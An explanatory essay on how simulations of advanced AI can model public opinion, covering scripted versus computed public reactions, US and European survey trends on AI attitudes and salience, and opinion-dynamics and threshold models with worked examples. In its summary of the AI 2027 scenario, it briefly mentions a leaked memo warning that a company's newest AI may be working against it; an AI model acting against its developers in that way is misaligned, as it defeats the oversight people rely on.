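# Modelling public opinion and cultural change in simulations of how society responds to advanced AI

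## What it means to include the public in a simulation of advanced AI

A simulation of advanced AI works through, step by step, what could happen as AI systems come to match or outdo people at most intellectual work. It may be a written story with dates and figures, a role-play exercise, or a set of equations that a computer runs forward in time. The people who build these simulations tend to start with how much computing power companies buy, how fast the systems improve, and what rival governments do, and they add the public later or not at all. But the public can change what companies build and what governments allow by using AI or refusing to, voting, and turning up at planning meetings.

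A modeller can leave the public out of the simulation or fix the public's reaction in advance. A third option is to write rules for how people react, so that their reaction depends on what happens in the simulation.

Suppose an AI system that runs part of a country's electricity grid makes a bad error, and a large city loses power for three days in winter, killing people. If the modeller has fixed the public's reaction in advance, opposition to AI jumps to 60% that month and parliament passes a licensing law in the spring. Opposition reaches the same 60% whether the company confesses within the hour or hides its records for a month. If the modeller has left the public out, the accident is only an engineering problem. The company repairs the system, the grid operator perhaps hires a competitor, and development continues at nearly the old speed. Any new law comes from officials acting for their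 own reasons.

If the modeller works out how the public reacts, the same accident can lead to different outcomes. How much worry rises depends on what people already thought of AI and who they hear the news from. The worry may last until an election and lead to a law that delays the next system. Alternatively, people may keep using AI at work while news coverage shifts to other topics and no law passes. If a second accident then happens a year later, the public will have already lived through one.

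Public reaction is exogenous to a simulation if the modeller scripts it, so that nothing that happens during the run can alter it. It is endogenous if the model calculates it from its other parts. Leaving public reaction out amounts to assuming that it doesn't affect the outcome.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company named OpenBrain, and it mostly scripts the public's reactions. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the company's newest AI may be working against it. A "massive backlash" follows, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. The chain of causes is sensible, and the authors drew on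 about 25 role-play exercises as well as their own judgement, but a reader cannot find out what the 20% would have been if the memo had leaked in June.

The same story leaves out any public unrest large enough to slow AI down. A critic wrote an alternative timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slowed it. The AI Futures Project replied that each such shock was less likely than not, so none belonged in a story built from the most likely events. It used a 30% chance for each as an example. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one happens roughly two times in three. The group made the same point without the calculation. A story built this way can therefore mislead about the overall course of events, even if it is right to leave out public unrest at each step.

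Working out the public's reaction within the simulation is the least developed option for AI, although climate researchers have tried it, as Moore (2022) describes in *How to model society's response to climate change*. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the joint modelling of firms, users and regulators among six directions for future research. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) argues that most studies of attitudes to AI offer no transparent way to simulate how those attitudes might shift. It uses a 2023 German survey to build a Bayesian network, a chart of which beliefs carry information about which others, with probabilities attached. One can set a person's exposure to information in the network and read off the likely effect on support for regulation. Because the data come from a single survey, the network does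 not model change over time.

### Attitude, salience and behaviour

An attitude is one person's settled favourable or unfavourable view of something, here AI or a rule about it. Public opinion is the distribution of attitudes across a population, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. A country where everyone is mildly wary of AI can have the same average attitude as one split between enthusiasts and people who want AI banned, so a simulation that tracks only the average will treat the two countries alike.

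Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026 and found 39% pessimistic and 18% optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay published by mid-2026, McGuire called AI "deeply unpopular" and noted that it was absent from Gallup's latest list of the issues most important to American voters. McGuire nonetheless expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. Since attitudes are already mostly negative, this is a prediction about salience. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI ranks low partly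 because politicizing it reduces its potential to mobilize people.

An issue can also become less salient while people remain just as worried about it. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that an economic crisis can push immigration out of voters' minds even when nothing about immigration has changed. So the blackout in the example might barely change attitudes to AI but still transform the politics, if people who were already wary begin to vote on the issue.

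Salience is hard to measure because the usual survey question asks for the most important *problem* facing the country, and a person may think AI very important without seeing it as a problem yet. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared answers to that question with answers about the most important *issue*. The two sets were very similar, and both mostly reflected what people saw as a problem. They concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". A modeller who uses "most important problem" figures to represent salience in a simulation is therefore likely to understate how much people care about a danger that has not arrived.

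Behaviour is distinct from opinion, and the behaviour that matters most here is adoption, meaning that people and organisations take up AI and continue to use it. Gallup (2026) reports that Gen Z adults in the United States have grown more negative toward AI "despite their adoption of the technology". People use many things they resent, particularly when a school or an employer expects it. A simulation that computed use directly from approval would get this group's use wrong, along with everything that depends on it.

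### Opinion dynamics and cultural evolution

Two research traditions offer ways to make public opinion endogenous. One is opinion dynamics, the study of mathematical models in which people revise their views in response to those of others. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) write the opinion of person *i* at time *t* as *x*ᵢ(*t*), which can be a yes or no, a point on a five-step survey scale, or any number between −1 and 1. The modeller supplies a rule for what happens when people interact: they might move closer together, move apart, or listen only to people like themselves. Applying the rule repeatedly across a population shows whether it ends in agreement, in several camps, or in two hostile ones. The output is a full distribution of views, which is what public opinion is, but the modeller has to decide beforehand what the question is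 and what −1 and 1 mean.

Research on cultural evolution follows which ideas and practices people copy, alter and keep. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines cultural evolution as the idea that cultural change is an evolutionary process, which researchers can therefore study with evolutionary tools. "AI is coming for our jobs" and "it's only autocomplete" would be two competing variants, each with its own rate of spread. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) cautions that counting who believes what is not enough to show that culture is evolving, because that depends on the mechanism of change. If a million people turn against AI because each of them separately lost a job to it, the belief has become more common without anyone copying it. The evolutionary account fits if they turn against it because of a story that changed as it spread. AI complicates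 this account because, as Han and colleagues point out, AI systems now produce cultural material and filter what reaches people.

Starnini and colleagues treat cultural dynamics as a neighbouring field and leave it out of their review. A simulation that runs for several years probably needs elements of both opinion and cultural dynamics, because people will change their minds about current questions and will also meet claims about AI that nobody is making yet.

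### The loop

AI systems take over tasks, help some patients and cause some accidents. People experience a few of these effects directly and hear about the others through news and conversation. The effects and the news about them change public opinion, meaning which side people take and how much they care. Opinion then changes rules through elections, legislators and local planning boards. It also changes use, as people and organisations take up AI, avoid it or drop it. Rules and use change what AI does next, which in turn changes opinion again.

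In a feedback loop, a change in one part of a system affects other parts, which in turn affect the part where the change began. Feedback can dampen a change. For example, an accident leads to stricter rules, the rules prevent further accidents, and as worry fades, so does the pressure for more rules. Feedback can also amplify a change, as when wider use of AI makes people dependent on it, dependence makes them reluctant to restrict it, and use widens further. Both effects can occur at once, and which is stronger may depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

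Every link in the loop is a hypothesis, and some look stronger than others. There is decent evidence that public opinion can affect the technology. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who described public pushback as "a binding constraint, particularly around data center buildout", and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that setbacks to data centres were reducing investors' confidence. The link from worry to policy demands looks weaker in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which describes a survey study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. Losing a job might well have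 a stronger effect than reading a forecast in a questionnaire.

Public opinion can also change while a law is being written. The European Union's AI Act took from 2021 to 2024 to get from proposal to final text, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found significant changes in acceptance of AI between 2022 and 2023. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the blackout raises support for strict rules by 20 percentage points, and that half of what remains of that rise disappears every six months. After three years it has halved six times, leaving 20/64, or about 0.3 points. Almost none of the added support is left by the law's final vote unless something keeps the concern alive, such as a party, a campaign or another accident.

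The delay in the public's response is also the best argument for leaving the public out of a simulation. The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued that AI progress will slow as AI becomes more important, partly because of a societal backlash. The AI Futures Project answered that in its scenario the decisive period of development lasts about a year and happens mostly out of public view, before most people have encountered the systems. Leicht had anticipated this objection, and argues that companies cannot keep raising the money they need without successful, widely used products. If the AI Futures Project is right, public opinion affects development too slowly to matter during that year, and a scripted public is a fair simplification. Opposition to data centres somewhat supports Leicht's view, because people can see large data centres even when companies keep their models secret. But a company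 may already have enough computing power by the time local opposition takes effect.

### What a model is for

How much evidence a model of the public needs depends on its purpose. Some models isolate a mechanism. A classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, in which simulated households that want only a modest share of neighbours like themselves end up in sharply divided districts. It showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, though not what had divided any real city. A model of this kind must be free of programming errors, and its result must hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. It doesn't need survey data, but it also can't support a claim about what Americans will think of AI in 2028.

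Other models are for exploring scenarios. The think tank CFG publishes a set of AI futures, each with two endings. In one of them, "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. A scenario writer does not have to judge which future is most likely, but each step should be plausible given what people already know, the assumptions should be explicit, and the set should be varied enough to include possibilities that a planner would otherwise miss. If the writer assigns a public mood to each ending, readers can examine what that mood would mean for policy, but they cannot learn when it would arise.

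Forecasts face the hardest test. A forecast must make a checkable claim before the answer is known, and it should beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year's poll will look like this year's. Reproducing old polls is weak evidence, because a modeller who can see the results can keep adjusting the model until it fits them. A model needs validation, meaning a check against observations that were not used to build it.

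A work's format does not show which of these standards applies. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", so it is a forecast in the form of a story. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the same team, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would be a mistake to mark it down if events turn out differently. The group has made at least one checkable claim about the public in 2027. It predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll that year, in defence of its view that even very capable hacking AIs would cause only a limited public response. It reasoned that the poll's results are hard to shift, because climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1% the month before.

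## What surveys show about attitudes to AI, and what a model must reproduce

Modellers can check a simulation of public opinion about AI against about five years of surveys, most of them American. The surveys show four patterns that a plausible model could easily miss. Concern about AI has fallen as well as risen. Many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe do not treat it as a political priority. People have become more familiar with AI without coming to like it more. In 2026, young adults turned against AI faster than anyone else.

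### Concern has not moved in one direction

Since 2023, Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who answered "more harm" fell from 40% in May 2023 (5,458 adults; Bentley-Gallup, *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*) to 31% a year later (5,835 adults; Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share was still 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%. About half of respondents say AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

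The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results from 2021 to June 2026. The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults.

| Year | Gallup: more harm than good, all adults | Ages 18–29 | McClain and Park: more concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
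|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | – | – | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 40% | 30% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 31% | 27% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 31% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 39% | 47% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's national figure for people who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points in a single year and has barely changed since. Gallup, which asks whether AI does more harm than good, recorded a dip in 2024 that Pew did not. Both can be right, because a person can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited. A model that gives each person one number for "attitude to AI" therefore also needs a rule for turning that number into an answer to each survey question.

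Age groups also moved in opposite directions while Pew's national figure stayed flat. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A model that kept everyone's views fixed over those three years would match the national figure almost perfectly but be badly wrong about two of the four age groups.

The Bentley-Gallup series is the harder test because a model has to produce both the 2024 fall in worry and the 2026 reversal without the modeller specifying either in advance. A model in which new products and accidents can only add to worry cannot produce the fall, while one in which people simply get used to AI produces the fall but misses the reversal.

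### Grave belief can coexist with low salience

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who held that belief but did not put AI in their top two. The other 2% or so of voters did both. They make up roughly 7% of the believers, so believers seem hardly any more likely than voters overall to rank AI as a top issue, though rounding could shift the 7% by a few points either way.

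Jain and colleagues suggest that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. They note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, and that the exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Some of the 27% may also not have thought about extinction until the pollster asked. Either way, a modeller cannot calculate salience from how bad people expect things to get, and should treat it as a separate variable with its own causes.

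AI's low place in Blue Rose Research's issue ranking fits this pattern. Before the November midterm elections, voters' leading issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

Low salience can rise quickly, though. The pollster Navigator Research asks Americans to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, while 61% still chose inflation and the cost of living. Over much of the same period, overall attitudes to AI hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 53% expected AI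 to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March. So a model should be able to reproduce a tripling in the salience of AI with little change in attitudes.

### Familiarity and use rise while approval does not

Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who think AI does more good than harm fell from 13% to 9%.

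Swiss data show the same thing. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares a survey of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 with one of 1,488 people in July and August 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two, and by the second survey 45% of respondents had tried it. Both times, researchers asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The share of answers saying that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%.

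The milder answers, such as "rather unacceptable", barely changed, so most of the growth was in outright rejection. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. University graduates' acceptance stayed about the same. Because the study compares two samples rather than following individuals, it cannot show whether the people who tried ChatGPT were the ones who became less accepting of AI. It also does not establish that ChatGPT caused the change, and news coverage of AI in Switzerland also grew a great deal in these years.

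A comparison between countries also suggests that using AI does not by itself make people trust it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) compares two countries with different levels of use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) but similar levels of trust in it. Its sources include a Danish report whose title describes Danes as using more AI but sceptical about its spread.

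Approval of AI has not grown as its use has spread, although users like AI more than non-users at any given moment. In Navigator Research's October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious. Among people who used AI rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. A modeller who concluded from this survey alone that using AI makes people like it would wrongly forecast growing approval as AI spreads. A better explanation may be that people who already liked AI took it up first, and that later users, some of whom had little choice, kept the doubts they already had.

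Americans who use AI daily are about as likely to want more regulation of it as those who don't use it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October, in which 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

### Young adults turned most sharply in 2026

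Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026, the largest increase in any age group in Gallup's survey. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

But young adults account for only part of the national change. They make up roughly a fifth of the adult population, so their 11-point rise contributed about 2 of the 8 points by which the national figure rose. The figure for everyone else must have risen by about 7 points on average. Opinion among young adults also began to shift a year earlier. Their figure had already risen by 9 points in 2025, when the national figure did not change, and concern among under-30s in the Pew series rose by 8 points in each of the two years.

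Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older people on some questions and less so on others. The polling firm YouGov found in May 2026 that 64% of under-30s thought AI was moving too fast, against 79% of people aged 65 and over. Under-30s were also the most optimistic about AI's long-term effects. Yet 60% of them were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, a higher share than among older people. A model has to reproduce how quickly young adults' attitudes changed, and concern about jobs seems to be part of the reason they did. If everyone in the model follows the same rule and hears the same news, attitudes will change together across age groups, which did not happen.

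### The level in autumn 2026, and why separate polls do not make a trend

By the autumn, large majorities of Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. In October, 66% of Navigator Research's respondents wanted more regulation, and 76% in the University of Southern California survey said the government was doing too little.

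Combining different pollsters' figures into one series may give a misleading trend. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 57% said in January that AI was moving too fast. YouGov found 71% in May and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Together, these figures suggest that alarm grew through the spring and eased by the autumn, but other evidence suggests that concern rose in September.

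Most of the rise from January to May may come from a difference in the answer options. Blue Rose Research's January survey counted 15% as "not sure", while YouGov's three answers about pace add up to 100%. Leaving out the "not sure" group raises the January share who said "too fast" from 57% to 67%, which removes 10 of the 14 points. The later fall of 7 points also has several possible explanations. YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys for payment, whereas AP-NORC selects its panel at random from the population. AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI in the United States.

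The problem can be written as a small equation. Let *y* be the published figure, μ the share of the population that holds the view at time *t*, *h* the amount by which pollster *p*'s methods and wording push the figure up or down, and *e* the error from interviewing only a sample:

*y*(*p*, *t*) = μ(*t*) + *h*(*p*) + *e*

Even without sampling error, one figure from YouGov and one from AP-NORC give two equations with four unknowns: opinion in May, opinion in September, and an *h* for each pollster. The change in opinion could therefore be almost anything. When one pollster repeats the same question in the same way, *h* is the same both times and cancels out of the difference.

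*h* can be large. Blue Rose Research published two questions about optimism side by side. When people were asked about AI's long-term impact on society, pessimists outnumbered optimists by about two to one. When they were asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Similarly, 53% chose "more harm than good" in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Only 39% did in Gallup's, but Gallup also offered "equal" as an answer, which 52% chose.

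Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* notes that a British survey found people saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI, which seems to differ from the Swiss findings. But the British survey asked about general uses such as virtual assistants, and it was conducted before ChatGPT was released. It is therefore safer to test a simulation against changes within each survey series, and to treat differences between pollsters as uncertainty about the level of each attitude.

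### How attitudes fit together in one person

To start a simulation, a modeller needs more than correct totals. Each simulated person has to hold a set of views that a real person might hold together. *Understanding support for AI regulation* offers a way to generate such people for Germany, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over in June 2023. Its Bayesian network breaks the probability of any full set of answers into smaller pieces:

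P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ)

Each *X* is an answer or a personal characteristic, and its "parents" are the items with an arrow leading to it in the network. To create one simulated German, the computer draws a sex, then an education level using the probabilities for that sex, then a level of interest in AI that depends on both. It then draws answers on whether the person sees AI as a risk or an opportunity, whether they fear it will become uncontrollable, whether they find the European Union's rules strict enough, and finally whether they want legal requirements for AI at all.

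A calculation from the study's tables shows the benefit. About 40% of respondents strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, and 32% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough. If a modeller drew the two answers independently, 0.40 × 0.32, or about 13%, of the simulated public would hold both views. In the network, 48% of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable also thought the rules were not strict enough, so the share holding both views is 0.40 × 0.48, or about 19%. Independent draws would leave out a third of the people who seem most likely to press for tougher rules.

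The network also shows which views are poor predictors of each other. Only 7% of people with no interest in AI had heard of the EU's planned regulation, compared with 40% of the very interested. But interest was almost no help in predicting whether someone wanted legal requirements. Overall, 90% of people supported them, including 73% even of those who thought the EU's rules too strict.

A model must also get trust right. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023. They measured how dangerous people thought AI was, how far they trusted government, AI companies and AI itself, and how strongly they supported slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to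 AI explained 6 to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20 to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

Leaving out the demographic terms, their result for slowing AI down is approximately

*S* = 0.16*G* − 0.14*C* − 0.18*A* + 0.49*R* + noise

where *S* is support for slowing AI down, *G*, *C* and *A* are trust in government, companies and AI, and *R* is perceived risk. All are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, and average in everything else, scores about 0.8 points higher on the survey's seven-point scale of support. The noise matters just as much. More than half of the variation is unexplained, and a simulation without the noise term would have a far more orderly public than the real one.

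Trust in government has a positive effect on support for a slowdown and trust in companies has a negative one, but the same people tend to have both. Trust in government therefore has almost no correlation with support on its own, and its effect appears only when the other kinds of trust are held constant. A model that merged them into a single "trust" score would lose that effect. The government measure may not fully capture trust, because two of its three questions ask whether governments *can* regulate AI, and a person may believe that without trusting them to do it well.

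Like the German network, the AIMS analysis rests on a single survey. Both show how views go together across a population, which a simulation needs for its starting state, but not how much a person's support would rise if that person became more afraid. Both also date from 2023. Modellers usually correct for this by keeping the links between answers and reweighting the simulated people until the totals match current polls. Those totals have to include figures for each age group. Concern in the Pew series was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so a modeller who checked only the national figure would make no adjustment, and the simulation would start with too little worry among the young and too much among people in their fifties.

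## How people's views move one another: averaging, stubbornness and thresholds

Surveys can supply a simulation's starting public. To simulate how that public's views change over time, a modeller also has to choose a rule for how people influence one another.

An example with five people can show how much the choice matters. Each rates their support for restricting AI from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (the strictest possible). Ana starts at 0.1, Ben at 0.2, Carla at 0.4, Dev at 0.8 and Eva at 0.9, so the average is 0.48.

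### Averaging with fixed weights

The social psychologist John French proposed the simplest rule in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of all the views in the group, including their own:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* listens to person *j*. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. Suppose all five give their own view a weight of 0.6 and each of the other four a weight of 0.1. Ana's next view is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.29. Ben moves to 0.34, Carla to 0.44, Dev to 0.64 and Eva to 0.69. Each round halves everyone's distance from the average of 0.48, so all five views converge on it.

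*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that if people give at least some weight to their own views, a group always reaches consensus as long as one person's influence reaches everybody, directly or through others. The view they settle on depends on who listens to whom. In the tutorial's example, three people stand in a line, and each averages their own view with those of their immediate neighbours, giving each view equal weight. The middle person's starting view makes up 3/7 of the final consensus, and the other two contribute 2/7 each.

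People who never change their minds have a much larger effect. If Eva gives her own view a weight of 1 and the other four go on as before, everyone ends up at her view of 0.9. If Ana and Eva both refuse to move, Ben, Carla and Dev settle at 0.5, halfway between the two, whatever their own starting views were.

This rule predicts more agreement than real public opinion shows. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community (quoted in Hegselmann and Krause, 2002, *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*).

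### An anchor to one's first view

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was to let people listen to others without ever fully letting go of where they began. Person *i* has an anchor *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the rule becomes

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *g*ᵢ)[*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)]

If *g* is 0, this is the French-DeGroot rule, and if it is 1, the person never moves. If all five people have an anchor of one third and the other weights stay as they were, their views settle at 0.29, 0.34, 0.44, 0.64 and 0.69, exactly half as far from the average as they started. Further conversation doesn't change these values, because the pull of each person's first view balances the pull of the group.

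When some people are anchored to their starting views, a group reaches consensus only if all of those people agreed from the start. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which views start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person ignores everybody else. The others move much closer to that person's view, but the group remains divided.

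Lasting but limited disagreement is more realistic. The anchor can represent anything that conversation doesn't change, such as a person's job or religious beliefs. For AI, though, a modeller has to decide when people formed their first view. Many people had probably thought little about AI before ChatGPT, so a model that anchors them to an answer they gave in 2021 may tie them to a view they never firmly held.

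### Listening only to people who are close

Bounded confidence is the assumption that people are influenced only by views close enough to their own. Its two standard versions both appeared around 2000. In Hegselmann and Krause's, everyone moves at the same time, each to the plain average of all views no further than ε from their own:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = the average of every *x*ⱼ(*t*) for which |*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ ε

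If ε is 0.22, only Ben is close enough for Ana to hear, so she moves to 0.15. Ben hears Ana and Carla and moves to 0.23. Carla hears only Ben and moves to 0.30, while Dev and Eva hear only each other and meet at 0.85. In the second round, Ana, Ben and Carla are all within range of one another, and they meet at 0.23. The group has split into two camps that will never influence each other. If ε is 0.45 instead, Carla and Dev can hear each other from the start, and all five agree on 0.47 in the fourth round.

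| | Start | Averaging | Averaging with an anchor of one third | Bounded confidence, ε = 0.22 | Bounded confidence, ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Dev | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Eva | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

In the version by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, people meet in random pairs. If their views *x* and *x*′ differ by less than ε, each moves part of the way towards the other:

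*x* becomes *x* + μ(*x*′ − *x*), and *x*′ becomes *x*′ + μ(*x* − *x*′)

With μ at 0.5, they both move to the midpoint between their views. The same five people with the same openness can now end up divided differently depending on who happens to talk to whom. Suppose ε is 0.22 again. If Ana and Ben meet first, both move to 0.15, which leaves Carla 0.25 away and permanently out of reach, and the group ends in three camps. If Ben and Carla meet first, both move to 0.3, Ana is still close enough to join them, and the group ends in two camps.

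Hegselmann and Krause ran their version with 625 randomly chosen starting views. With ε at 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. With 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. The divisions begin at the ends of the scale. People with extreme views have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. People in the thinly populated space nearby then move towards these bunches, until a gap wider than ε opens up.

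A rough formula for the number of large camps in the pairwise model is 1/(2ε), because each camp absorbs people up to ε away on either side. In *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, Lorenz (2007) reports that Hegselmann and Krause's model produces consensus once ε reaches about 0.19. The five people above stay divided at 0.22 because there is nobody between Carla and Dev. Lorenz's figure assumes that views start out evenly distributed along the scale, and he notes that nearly every study had used that starting point. Real opinion about AI isn't evenly distributed, since about half of Americans tell Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. A modeller therefore shouldn't apply a consensus point from this literature to a survey.

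Results also change when people differ in how open they are. Lorenz reports that in the pairwise model, a mixture of people with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 can reach consensus even though neither group could do so alone. But they may agree on a view far from the original average, because open-minded people drift towards closed-minded ones. A few extremists who never change their views can sometimes draw the entire middle to one end. If that happens with opinions about AI, the average view in the first survey would be a poor predictor of the average in the last, and a modeller would do better to find out who won't change their mind.

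### Thresholds

Some decisions have no middle option, such as whether to sign a petition against a data centre or whether to use a chatbot at work. Starnini and colleagues point out that the spread of a behaviour through a population is, in its simplest form, opinion dynamics with two possible opinions.

A threshold is the number or share of others who must hold a view or act before a given person joins them. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and the riot grows this way until it includes all 100 people.

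If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join just one person, so the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter thought newspapers would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, the rule is

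*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12.2 points, participation stalls between 5% and 6%. At 12.3 points, almost everyone joins. No survey could measure thresholds accurately enough to tell those two crowds apart.

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly, however, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of being active that rises smoothly as more of the group takes part:

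*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the percentage already active. A lower *m* means more randomness. With *m* at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time, averaged over all possible gaps between *T* and *L*. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 1/(1 + *e*^0.2), or 45%, chance of joining in the next round. At least one of them will probably join and restart the riot.

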